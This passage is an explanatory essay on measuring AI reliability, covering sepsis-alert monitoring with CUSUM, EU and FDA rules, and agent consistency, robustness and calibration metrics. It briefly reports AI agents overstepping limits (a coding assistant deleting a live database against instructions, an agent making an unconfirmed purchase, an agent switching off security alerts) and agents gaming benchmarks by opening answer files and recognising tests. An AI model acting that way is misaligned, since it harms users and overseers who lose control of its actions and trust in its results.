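A useful log contains the time of each score, the measurements used to calculate it, the program version, what the staff did next and what happened to the patient. If the log omits the version, an average over two versions can hide that the newer one is worse. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the whole configuration, including connected tools and data sources, so that investigators can match a rise in errors to whatever changed at the time.

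The log also has to include cases in which nothing went wrong. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The incident shows one way such a chatbot can fail, but estimating how often it fails would also require knowing how many questions it answered. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them.

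### Comparing inputs with a reference period

Inputs are the quickest thing to check because nobody has to know the correct answers. The hospital compares the latest week's measurements with those from a period when the program was working well. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, or a third of the blood counts go missing, this comparison can reveal the problem within a day.

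Comparing current inputs with earlier ones is a poor way to find out whether the program is making more mistakes. The overall failure probability is p = Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i and pᵢ is the chance of failure on that kind. Comparing inputs can reveal a change in the shares but not in the chances of failure. A new sports-injury clinic might sharply lower the average age of the patients without changing the error rate. If the authorities revise the definition of sepsis, errors could rise while every input looks the same as before. With large samples, the comparison can also detect changes too small to matter. A standard test on 200,000 visits can detect a shift of a hundredth of a degree in average temperature, which has no medical importance.

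An alarm about inputs should therefore prompt a check of more cases for errors. Pan and colleagues also suggest tracking errors on sentinel cases, a fixed set with known answers that staff run through the system repeatedly. If nobody is supposed to have changed the program, a different score on a sentinel case points to a faulty data connection or an unannounced update. Because the sentinel cases stay the same, they cannot reveal a change in the patients.

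### Finding the correct answers

Staff look into the alerts they receive, which reveals false alarms but not missed cases. If 30 of 1,000 visits involve sepsis, and the program flags 25 of those along with 200 other visits, 5 missed cases remain among the 775 unflagged visits. A reviewer who picked unflagged records at random would have to read about 155 on average to find one missed case.

For sepsis, a computer can apply one of the official definitions to every record, and clinicians can check a sample of the results. Where that is impossible, reviewers can concentrate on the records most likely to contain a miss, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling. For example, they might read the record of every unflagged patient who later received antibiotics, and one in twenty of the other unflagged patients' records. Each miss in the second group then counts as twenty, because reviewers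 read only one in twenty of those records.

### A sequential test for a rising error rate

A monthly error rate varies by chance, and a hospital that waits for a year's figures will notice a decline late. Sequential tests update the evidence after every case. One of the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

The user chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that the test should detect. After each case, a running score S changes as follows:

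Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

where wₜ = ln(p₁/p₀) after an error and wₜ = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a correct result. The alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen level h.

At Mass General Brigham, an alert threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and missed 18%. Suppose a hospital requires at least 60% of cases to be caught, and wants a warning if the share missed rises to 33%, before it reaches the 40% limit. It can keep a running score, adding ln(0.33/0.18) = 0.606 for each missed case and subtracting 0.202 for each caught case. Dividing both numbers by 0.202 makes the score simple enough to keep on paper, because staff then add 3 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each catch. Starting from zero, the results missed, caught, caught, missed, missed and caught take the score to 3, 2, 1, 4, 7 and 6.

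The score never falls below zero, so a program's good years cannot offset later errors the way they can in a cumulative total like Waymo's.

An alarm level that gives fewer false alarms also takes longer to detect a real loss of reliability. The table gives the exact averages for this score, assuming that cases are independent and the score starts at zero.

| Alarm level | Cases until a false alarm, if 18% are missed | Cases until the alarm, if 33% are missed |
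|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 21 |
| 15 | 387 | 36 |
| 20 | 1,177 | 51 |

Raising the alarm level by 5 points makes false alarms roughly three times rarer and adds about 15 cases to the delay in detecting a real decline. At level 15, a hospital that labels ten sepsis cases a week would get a false alarm about every nine months and would notice the decline after three or four weeks. At level 20, it would get a false alarm less than once every two years and would notice the decline after about five weeks. Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the share of missed cases rose only to 25%, the alarm at level 15 would go off after 87 cases on average.

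The later the alarm, the more patients the program misses. Over 36 sepsis cases, a program that misses 33% fails about five more patients than one that misses 18%. If the hospital labels only one sepsis case in five, 180 cases pass before the alarm, and the program misses 27 more patients than it would have at the 18% rate. The hospital can shorten the delay only by checking more cases, accepting more false alarms or using a better test statistic, and CUSUM is already close to the best available for a sudden change of known size.

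Pan and colleagues warn that successive observations are often dependent, which undermines standard tests. For example, a faulty analyser might spoil a dozen results in one afternoon and trigger an alarm although the program is sound. The hospital can allow for this by replaying old logs to see how often an alarm set at a proposed level would have gone off. It should also decide beforehand how to respond to each alarm. The first response might be to check the data connections and review more cases. If the decline is real, the hospital could return to routine checks of every patient and then switch the program off.

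### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Measuring a model's reliability in use requires the correct answers, which arrive late for some systems. If a model predicts that a patient will attempt suicide within a year, an attempt in the second month confirms the prediction, but nobody can call it a false alarm until the year is over. An analyst who used only the recent cases with known outcomes would therefore overestimate the share of attempts and underestimate the share of false alarms. Comparing groups of patients after the full year avoids this bias, but the result then describes predictions made a year earlier.

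Other outcomes are never observed. A hospital may not learn that a patient fell ill elsewhere after leaving. A bank that refuses an applicant on a model's advice will not find out whether he would have repaid the loan, so its repayment records cover only the people the model approved. The model could be rejecting a growing number of reliable borrowers, and the repayment figures would not show it.

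Outcomes are hardest to interpret when the system's own advice has changed them. In the earlier example, the program caught 25 of 30 patients with sepsis and missed 5. If early antibiotics keep 9 of the 25 from meeting the definition of sepsis, the records will list 16 caught and 5 missed, and the apparent share of missed cases will rise from 17% to 24%. The score would drift towards an alarm because the program was helping. The records can also make the program look better than it is. Researchers usually identify suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm may look like a correct one.

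No statistical test can remove this problem, because the data don't show what would have happened without the alert. Hospitals could withhold a random share of alerts to find out, but few would withhold them for patients with high scores. They could more easily introduce the program on different wards at different dates and compare deaths, or run a new version silently for some weeks before staff see its scores. A silent test shows what happens without alerts only if no other alert is influencing treatment.

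### Failure reports and repairs

An alarm shows that errors have increased but not why. To find the cause, engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report each failure in a standard form, investigators assign it a type and look for the cause, someone makes a repair, and later records show whether that type of failure has become rarer. Pan and colleagues apply this to AI by treating retraining or a tighter restriction as a repair. They recommend modelling failures as repeated events over time, with the software version as one of the explanatory factors, so that analysts can compare failure rates before and after a repair.

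Comparing reliability before and after a repair requires the amount of use as well as the number of failures. Twelve failures in 40,000 uses and three in the next 10,000 are the same rate, although a list of incidents would suggest a large improvement. Repairs also tend to follow unusually bad periods, so the next period would probably have been better even without the repair. Rerunning the failed cases helps to check that the known fault is gone, but it cannot show that the repair introduced no new ones.

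After a repair, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies, and the formula p = Σ wᵢpᵢ helps to identify which. If developers retrain the sepsis program, its failure probabilities pᵢ need to be measured again, but the hospital's record of how often each kind of patient arrives is still valid. If the program stays the same but the hospital opens a cancer ward, the shares wᵢ need updating, and the old failure probabilities may still hold. The CUSUM score should also restart at zero after an update, with a new estimate of the acceptable error rate.

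### What a reliability case contains

A reliability case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues include in it the system's intended function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measures, tests, monitoring and limits, as well as the events that require a new assessment. A case for the sepsis program might contain the following.

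| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Warn staff about adult patients who are likely to develop sepsis |
| Operating conditions | The software version, alert threshold, wards and laboratory system |
| Definition of failure | Fewer than 60% of cases caught in a month, under a named definition of sepsis |
| Tests before use | Results of a silent trial, by ward and season |
| Monitoring | How staff find missed cases, the alarm level, the expected delay and who responds |
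| Known limits | No dependable score until a blood count comes back |
| Reasons to reassess | An update, a new laboratory format, a revised definition or an alarm |

The case should state the expected delay, because a promise to monitor is worth little without it. A hospital that reviews only twenty records a year could truthfully say that it monitors the program. An expiry date would also be sensible, since drift can happen without any of the listed events.

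### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and certain AI systems in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act treats explanation and reliability in separate articles. Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, and Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. Article 15 sets duties on accuracy, and Article 72 sets duties on monitoring after sale.

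| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its outputs, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limits | The type of explanation, and any test of its faithfulness |
| 86 | Clear and meaningful explanations, from the deployer, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How to produce them, and how to check them |
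| 15 | Appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, with the accuracy measures declared in the instructions | The measure and the level that counts as appropriate |
| 72 | A plan and a system for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime | The sample size, the alarm level and the acceptable delay |

A company could satisfy Article 86 by clearly explaining a decision, even if the accuracy of the system that made it was falling. Article 72 is much closer to what a hospital manager needs because it requires providers to keep evaluating whether their systems meet requirements that include those of Article 15. But a provider that chose a measure that made its system look good, or checked only the alerts for errors, might produce a monitoring report that seemed satisfactory but contained little information about missed cases. Article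 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

The right to an explanation applies only to systems listed in Annex III (with one category excepted), and only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. A rejected loan applicant could probably use it, but a patient could not if the sepsis program were high-risk only because it was part of a regulated medical device.

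In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections containing Articles 13 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in the technical standards meant to help companies comply. The regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 86. A law firm's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 86 probably have little effect yet, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that providers may use.

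Systems already on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption suits simple appliances better than learned algorithms, which can drift while their design stays the same. It could therefore cover some of the systems that most need monitoring.

Article 73 will also require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on this requirement. These reports are useful for finding dangerous types of failure, but they may not reveal a slow rise in missed diagnoses if no single incident stands out.

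### The FDA's rules for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application each time. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the plan covers performance evaluation and update procedures for each modification and assesses its impact on safety and effectiveness. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the update procedures should describe monitoring in real use, including how often it happens, what triggers a response and how to return to the previous version. A new version also needs a new device identifier, which makes it easier to separate the records of different versions.

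This is more specific about what to show before an update than the European text is. The manufacturer still proposes the changes, the tests and the pass marks, and the FDA judges them case by case. The plan also deals with changes the manufacturer intends to make, while drift affects devices that nobody has changed.

The FDA's position on drift is less settled. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency's draft guidance of January 2025 warns that performance "may change or degrade over time" and recommends that manufacturers generally have a plan for monitoring it. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, for guidance it intends to publish as resources permit. In September 2025 the agency also asked the public how to measure performance in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the agency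 thinks current evaluation methods do not effectively predict how devices will behave in real use. Its questions covered performance measures, sources of data and what should trigger a response, which a monitoring rule would have to specify.

The FDA's latest statement is a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some failures appear only in real use. But patients treated after a device's performance starts to decline and before anyone notices would bear more of the risk, so this approach makes sense only where outcomes are known quickly and someone has worked out how long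 detection is likely to take.

The paper sets no requirements, and it drew more than 500 comments, as RAPS's *GenAI* reports. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor both their own model and the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a device is built. When another company supplies the foundation model, the manufacturer may not control when it changes.

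## How is the reliability of AI agents measured?

Foundation models also power AI agents, which use tools and act on their surroundings to carry out a task over many steps. An airline's agent might look up a booking, check the fare rules, issue a refund and write to the customer. The sepsis program always gives the same score for the same measurements, but an agent may grant a refund on one attempt and refuse the same request on the next.

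Some of an agent's failures also do far more harm than others, but a plain success rate counts them all equally. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. An agent that puts a file in the wrong folder has also failed, but usually with much less harm.

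The success rate an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful, because a programmer reviews its suggestions. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, especially if nobody can tell beforehand which refunds it will get wrong.

### Succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

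0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Researchers write the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts as pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for the same agent is 99.999999%. A high pass@k shows that an agent can do a task, but an airline that hands every refund request to an agent needs a high pass^k.

The figure of 43% applies if the agent is equally likely to fail each task. If it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and completes the rest, the figure is 90%. Testers have to repeat the tasks to find out where an agent falls between the two.

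Having a second agent check the first one's work may help less than expected because both may fail together, which is also why separately written programs are a weak form of redundancy. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to do so. They also report that, in some hierarchies of agents, unauthorised actions became more common as work was delegated through more levels, even when the team completed more tasks.

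### Four parts of reliability

The classical definition of reliability requires a definition of failure, an operational profile and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that researchers have not yet settled any of these for agents. Failure is hard to define because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The operational profile and operating conditions are hard to specify because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing.

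In February 2026, researchers proposed a working method for measuring the reliability of AI agents, which they later presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It uses twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, in four groups that recur in the safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

| Part | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
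| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change slightly? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

### Consistency

Outcome consistency is the most important measure in the first group. Testers run each of T tasks several times and record p̂ₜ, the share of runs on task t that succeed. The score is

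C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Two agents that are both 50% accurate can get different scores. If the first always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, p̂ₜ is either 1 or 0, so (2p̂ₜ − 1)² is always 1 and the agent scores 1. If the second succeeds at random half the time on every task, p̂ₜ is 0.5 and the agent scores 0.

The second agent would score exactly 0 only over a large number of runs. In five runs it can't succeed exactly half the time, and it will sometimes succeed four or five times on a task by chance. Its expected score over five runs is 0.2, so a short test makes an erratic agent look a little steadier than it is.

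The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on average can't score below (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, even if its failures are completely random. Weak agents can also score high by failing consistently, so a high score is good only if the accuracy is acceptable. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, completed only 20.5% of a set of airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page.

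The other consistency measures compare how the agent worked on each run. One compares the types of action it used and their proportions. Another counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's. The last measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary, which matters to anyone who has to budget for them.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

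Testers measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent that solves 60% of tasks normally and 48% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also changed date formats and field names, and made 20% of tool calls fail, for example by timing out.

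That last test was milder than it sounds, because in the published pseudocode the test program retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so all three fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls.

For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing each task. Calibration measures how closely these ratings match the agent's success rate. Discrimination measures how well the ratings rank successes above failures, using AUROC.

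An agent can be well calibrated without being any help in finding its mistakes. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but a supervisor still has no idea which results to check. A second agent with the same success rate might state 95% after each success and 30% after each failure, so the supervisor could simply check the low ratings. The Brier score reflects both properties. With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), it is

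1 − average of (c − y)²

The first agent scores 0.79 and the second 0.97.

For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. Violations count 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, and the safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Under this formula, an agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report violations by severity. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score, which averages the other three parts, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset a rare disaster.

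### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing a database. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

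The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy.

Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. Many older models already scored close to 1 on tool faults and data formats, which left little room for improvement. A model that consistently fails also scores well on consistency. Comparing successive models gives more convincing evidence. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

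Outcome consistency stayed fairly low, between 0.55 and 0.87. An agent would score 0.85, for example, if one run in five ended differently from the rest on about a quarter of the tasks. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination improved less dependably. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had a discrimination of only 0.57, so its confidence ratings would hardly have helped a user decide which answers to check. The least accurate agent, at 12.9%, had a discrimination of 0.73. But an agent can do well on both measures, as another did with 68.5% accuracy and a discrimination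 of 0.80.

Few agents had much trouble with tool faults or changed formats, but the fault test rarely returned an error, so the result for faults is less impressive. Rewording the instructions caused larger drops, especially on GAIA. An agent that misreads a research question can start a different search and build each later step on the mistake, while one that misreads a refund request still has only a few possible actions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

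The study is a better guide to general patterns than to any single task. It includes only 26 airline tasks, so each one counts for almost 4% of the result. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that task, by the clean-run calculation used for self-driving cars.

The researchers also found faults in their own test software and fixed them before the final version. Some agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and others went straight to websites that hosted copies of them. File names also revealed which benchmark was running, which matters because some models recognise tests. A missing software component made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. An agent gets full marks for outcome consistency if it always looks up the answer or if it can never open the file, so testers have to read records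 of the runs as well as check the scores.

### Repeated success in a newer model

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its results therefore do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may be much more consistent.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions in the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The questions are about figures a business analyst might need from spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

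A leading model, then, failed at least once in five attempts on more than a third of the questions. This result is compatible with different levels of consistency. If the model failed those questions every time, it would be right 62.5% of the time on a single attempt and perfectly consistent. If it got each of them right four times out of five, it would be right 92.5% of the time on a single attempt but inconsistent on those questions. Readers can tell these cases apart if the developer publishes both the single-attempt and five-attempt scores.

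### How often models guess

An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask, decline or guess. Guessing is especially harmful because an agent may act on the guess, for example by charging a customer under a baggage rule that doesn't exist. Pan and colleagues argue that testers should count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and declines or passes the case to a person.

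Many tests do the opposite. As Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, pointed out, a test that rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. Its own test of factual knowledge penalises wrong answers. It also measures how often a model guesses when it does not know, which the firm calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

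Reported guessing rates range from 4% to 92%. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model was the most accurate of 40 but had a guessing rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In the firm's autumn results on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so earlier and later figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the fall from 88% to 11% or less among Google's models is too large for the change in questions alone to explain.

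A low guessing rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are right, so the rate is misleading unless it is reported with accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon also had a net score of 54, which is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The two figures together imply that it gets about 59 questions in 100 right and 5 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 36. A model that got 20 right, 5 wrong and declined 75 would have a guessing rate of about 6%, lower than Carbon's, but a fifth of its answers would be wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

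### Is reliability just capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more capable is not enough to make them reliable, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that always succeeded would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could correctly state complete confidence every time. But they also expect people to keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

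This reply works less well for an agent with a fixed job. An agent that handles refunds almost perfectly still does so after someone writes a harder test. The lowest possible outcome consistency also rises with accuracy, from 0 at 50% to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so the objection is right that high enough accuracy makes an agent consistent. It may not secure the other parts of reliability. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds with 99% accuracy still fails on about 100 of them, and it matters a great deal whether those failures are small or ruinous and whether staff can spot them from the agent's low confidence.

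Another objection is that variation is sometimes desirable. People who use an agent to brainstorm want different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several approaches to a task may be better at getting around an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each measure to suit their purpose, or drop it. This is sensible, but a developer who picks the weights after seeing the results could leave out whatever the agent does badly. Users should therefore decide which measures matter before the test.

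### Repeated runs and the passage of time

When testers run a task five times in one week, they measure how much an agent varies under nearly constant conditions. With deliberate randomness turned off, the remaining variation comes from sources such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. Over several years, an airline's agent is more likely to fail because of changes that rarely happen within a single week, such as new fare rules, a supplier's redesigned booking system or the provider's replacement of the model.

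Suppose the agent handles every test request correctly in January, but a new fare system makes it fail every one in June. It would score 1 for outcome consistency in both months. Running the test a thousand times in January would make that month's estimate more precise, but would not show that the agent would fail in June.

Even a single long session can reveal problems that short tests miss. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones led to invented facts and hostile replies. Rabanser and colleagues allowed agents ten minutes for each GAIA task and five for each airline task. They also changed field names and date formats, which imitates some of the changes that happen over years, but only those the researchers thought of. The trend on their dashboard compares different models by release date and does not follow any one agent over time.

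They recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals, on benchmarks whose tools and data change as real ones do. An airline could do something similar by testing its agent on the same refund requests several times a month, as long as staff update the correct answers when the rules change.

Frequent updates prevent any one version of an agent from building a long record, as retraining does for other learned algorithms. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An airline that always moved to the newest model would have used GPT-5.2 for less than five months before replacing it.

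## What can explanations add to evidence of reliability?

Explanations are available on a new version's first day, long before it has a record of use. They are not an adequate substitute for that record, because current methods often describe models inaccurately and even a perfect explanation would leave out something essential.

### A changing mix of patients

Suppose a sepsis program classifies 99% of a hospital's medical patients correctly, but only 80% of patients recovering from surgery, whose fevers and fast heart rates often have other causes. If surgical patients make up 5% of visits, the program's overall accuracy is

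0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.98

Then a nearby hospital closes its operating theatres, and surgical patients rise to 40% of visits:

0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.91

The program now makes about 86 errors per 1,000 visits instead of 20, although nobody has changed it. It would give any patient the same score as before, and a faithful explanation of that score would also be the same. An auditor could read the explanation of every possible case without learning that the error rate had more than quadrupled.

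A failure rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs, and no explanation of the model contains that information or the correct answers. With a complete description of the program, an engineer could calculate its score for any patient but could not determine whether the patient has sepsis. Schuster and Boge quote a remark that "explanation" in this field means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call software reliability a user-centred property because it depends on what the users do. Their method for assessing classifiers therefore requires an operational profile.

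An explanation could still help the hospital by showing that the program treats a fever after surgery like any other fever. Staff would then have a reason to measure the program's accuracy separately for surgical patients and other patients. If it is 80% for surgical patients and 99% for the others, overall accuracy is 0.99 − 0.19w, where w is the share of surgical patients. A hospital that needs 95% accuracy must therefore act before w passes 21%. The explanation could prompt staff to watch w, but they can only get the two accuracy figures from cases with known answers.

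### Finding irrelevant cues

The pneumonia network that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk is a well-known case of a model that scored well for a bad reason. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues described another case, in neural networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did very well on new images from the sources they had trained on, but much worse on images from other hospitals. In much of the training data, the X-rays of infected and uninfected people came from different sources, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Explanation methods highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the text markers that technicians place on X-rays.

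The poor results at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped show what it was. DeGrave and colleagues also made a stronger argument for explanations. A misleading cue may work at the next hospital too, and then a test there will not expose it. The model would pass the test but fail later, when somebody changed the markers or the X-ray machine.

In both cases, people could recognise the bad reason once they saw it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They tried three types of explanation: feature attributions, measures of how strongly a model responds to a concept such as stripes, and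 rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output.

None of the three was effective at revealing a cue the user did not already know about, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted cue when it did not. An explanation that reveals no problem is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, and one that appears to reveal a problem needs checking.

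*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a planted cue with those of models that do not. If the two sets differ, the explanations must contain some information about the cue, so the paper suggests that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a person can fail to notice information in an explanation, even when it is obvious. Clinicians, for example, saw heatmaps that highlighted bones and still followed a biased model. A hospital also has no version of its own model that does not rely on the cue, so it cannot make the same comparison.

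### Choosing what to test

An explanation only has to suggest an experiment to be useful, as with the text classifier that relied on message headers. If a heatmap highlights the marker on an X-ray, a tester can erase the marker and run the network again.

Explanations can also help a hospital use its reviewers' time well. Dong and colleagues describe two methods that use information about the model to choose test cases. The first, by Li and colleagues, divides the cases into groups and samples from each. The second, by Guerriero and colleagues, uses information about which cases the model is likely to misclassify, while keeping the estimate of its accuracy unbiased. The information about the model could come from an explanation, though it doesn't have to.

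Suppose clinicians have time to establish the right answer for 1,000 of the hospital's visits. With the original mix of patients, a random sample would include about 50 surgical patients. If an explanation had already identified surgical patients as a likely weak spot, the hospital could instead review 175 surgical and 825 medical patients, then weight each group by its real share of visits. That split is close to the best possible, and it would estimate the overall error rate as precisely as a random sample of about 1,460 visits.

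The benefit is larger if the mix of patients later changes. If 40% are surgical patients, overall accuracy depends mainly on the program's accuracy for that group, and an estimate based on 175 surgical patients is much more precise than one based on 50. The hospital's margin of error for the new overall accuracy would be a little over half as wide as with the random sample.

This saving depends on sampling both groups. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find as many errors as possible from testing to estimate reliability. A tester who follows an explanation to 100 suspicious records and finds 30 errors has learned a lot about those records, but the program's failure rate is not 30%. If she finds none, the program may still be failing somewhere that the explanation gave her no reason to look. Testers should therefore always choose some cases at random.

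### Tracing the cause of a failure

Knowing why a system failed can help engineers test for similar failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications. Knowing this, engineers can test other instructions that are easy to apply too broadly, such as an order to delete temporary files or to stop emailing customers. Without the explanation, they might only have restricted the agent's access to the alerts.

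An explanation usually suggests a possible cause without proving it. According to Schuster and Boge, SHAP does not generally establish causal relations, though it can sometimes identify possible causes for researchers to confirm by experiment. If an explanation attributes a missed sepsis case to a missing laboratory value, staff can restore the value, change nothing else and see whether the score rises. If it does, they will know the cause of that miss, but not of the program's other misses.

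The cause of a failure may also lie outside the model. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, an underwater robot might hit a rock only if its image classifier misses the rock and its sonar fails at the same time. If the classifier misses the rock on 1 in 1,000 approaches, the sonar fails on 1 in 100, and the two failures are independent, the robot hits a rock on 1 in 100,000 approaches. An explanation of the classifier covers only one branch of this tree. It would not help engineers find a fault in the sonar, or a cause such as muddy water that disables both.

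### Explanations and prior belief

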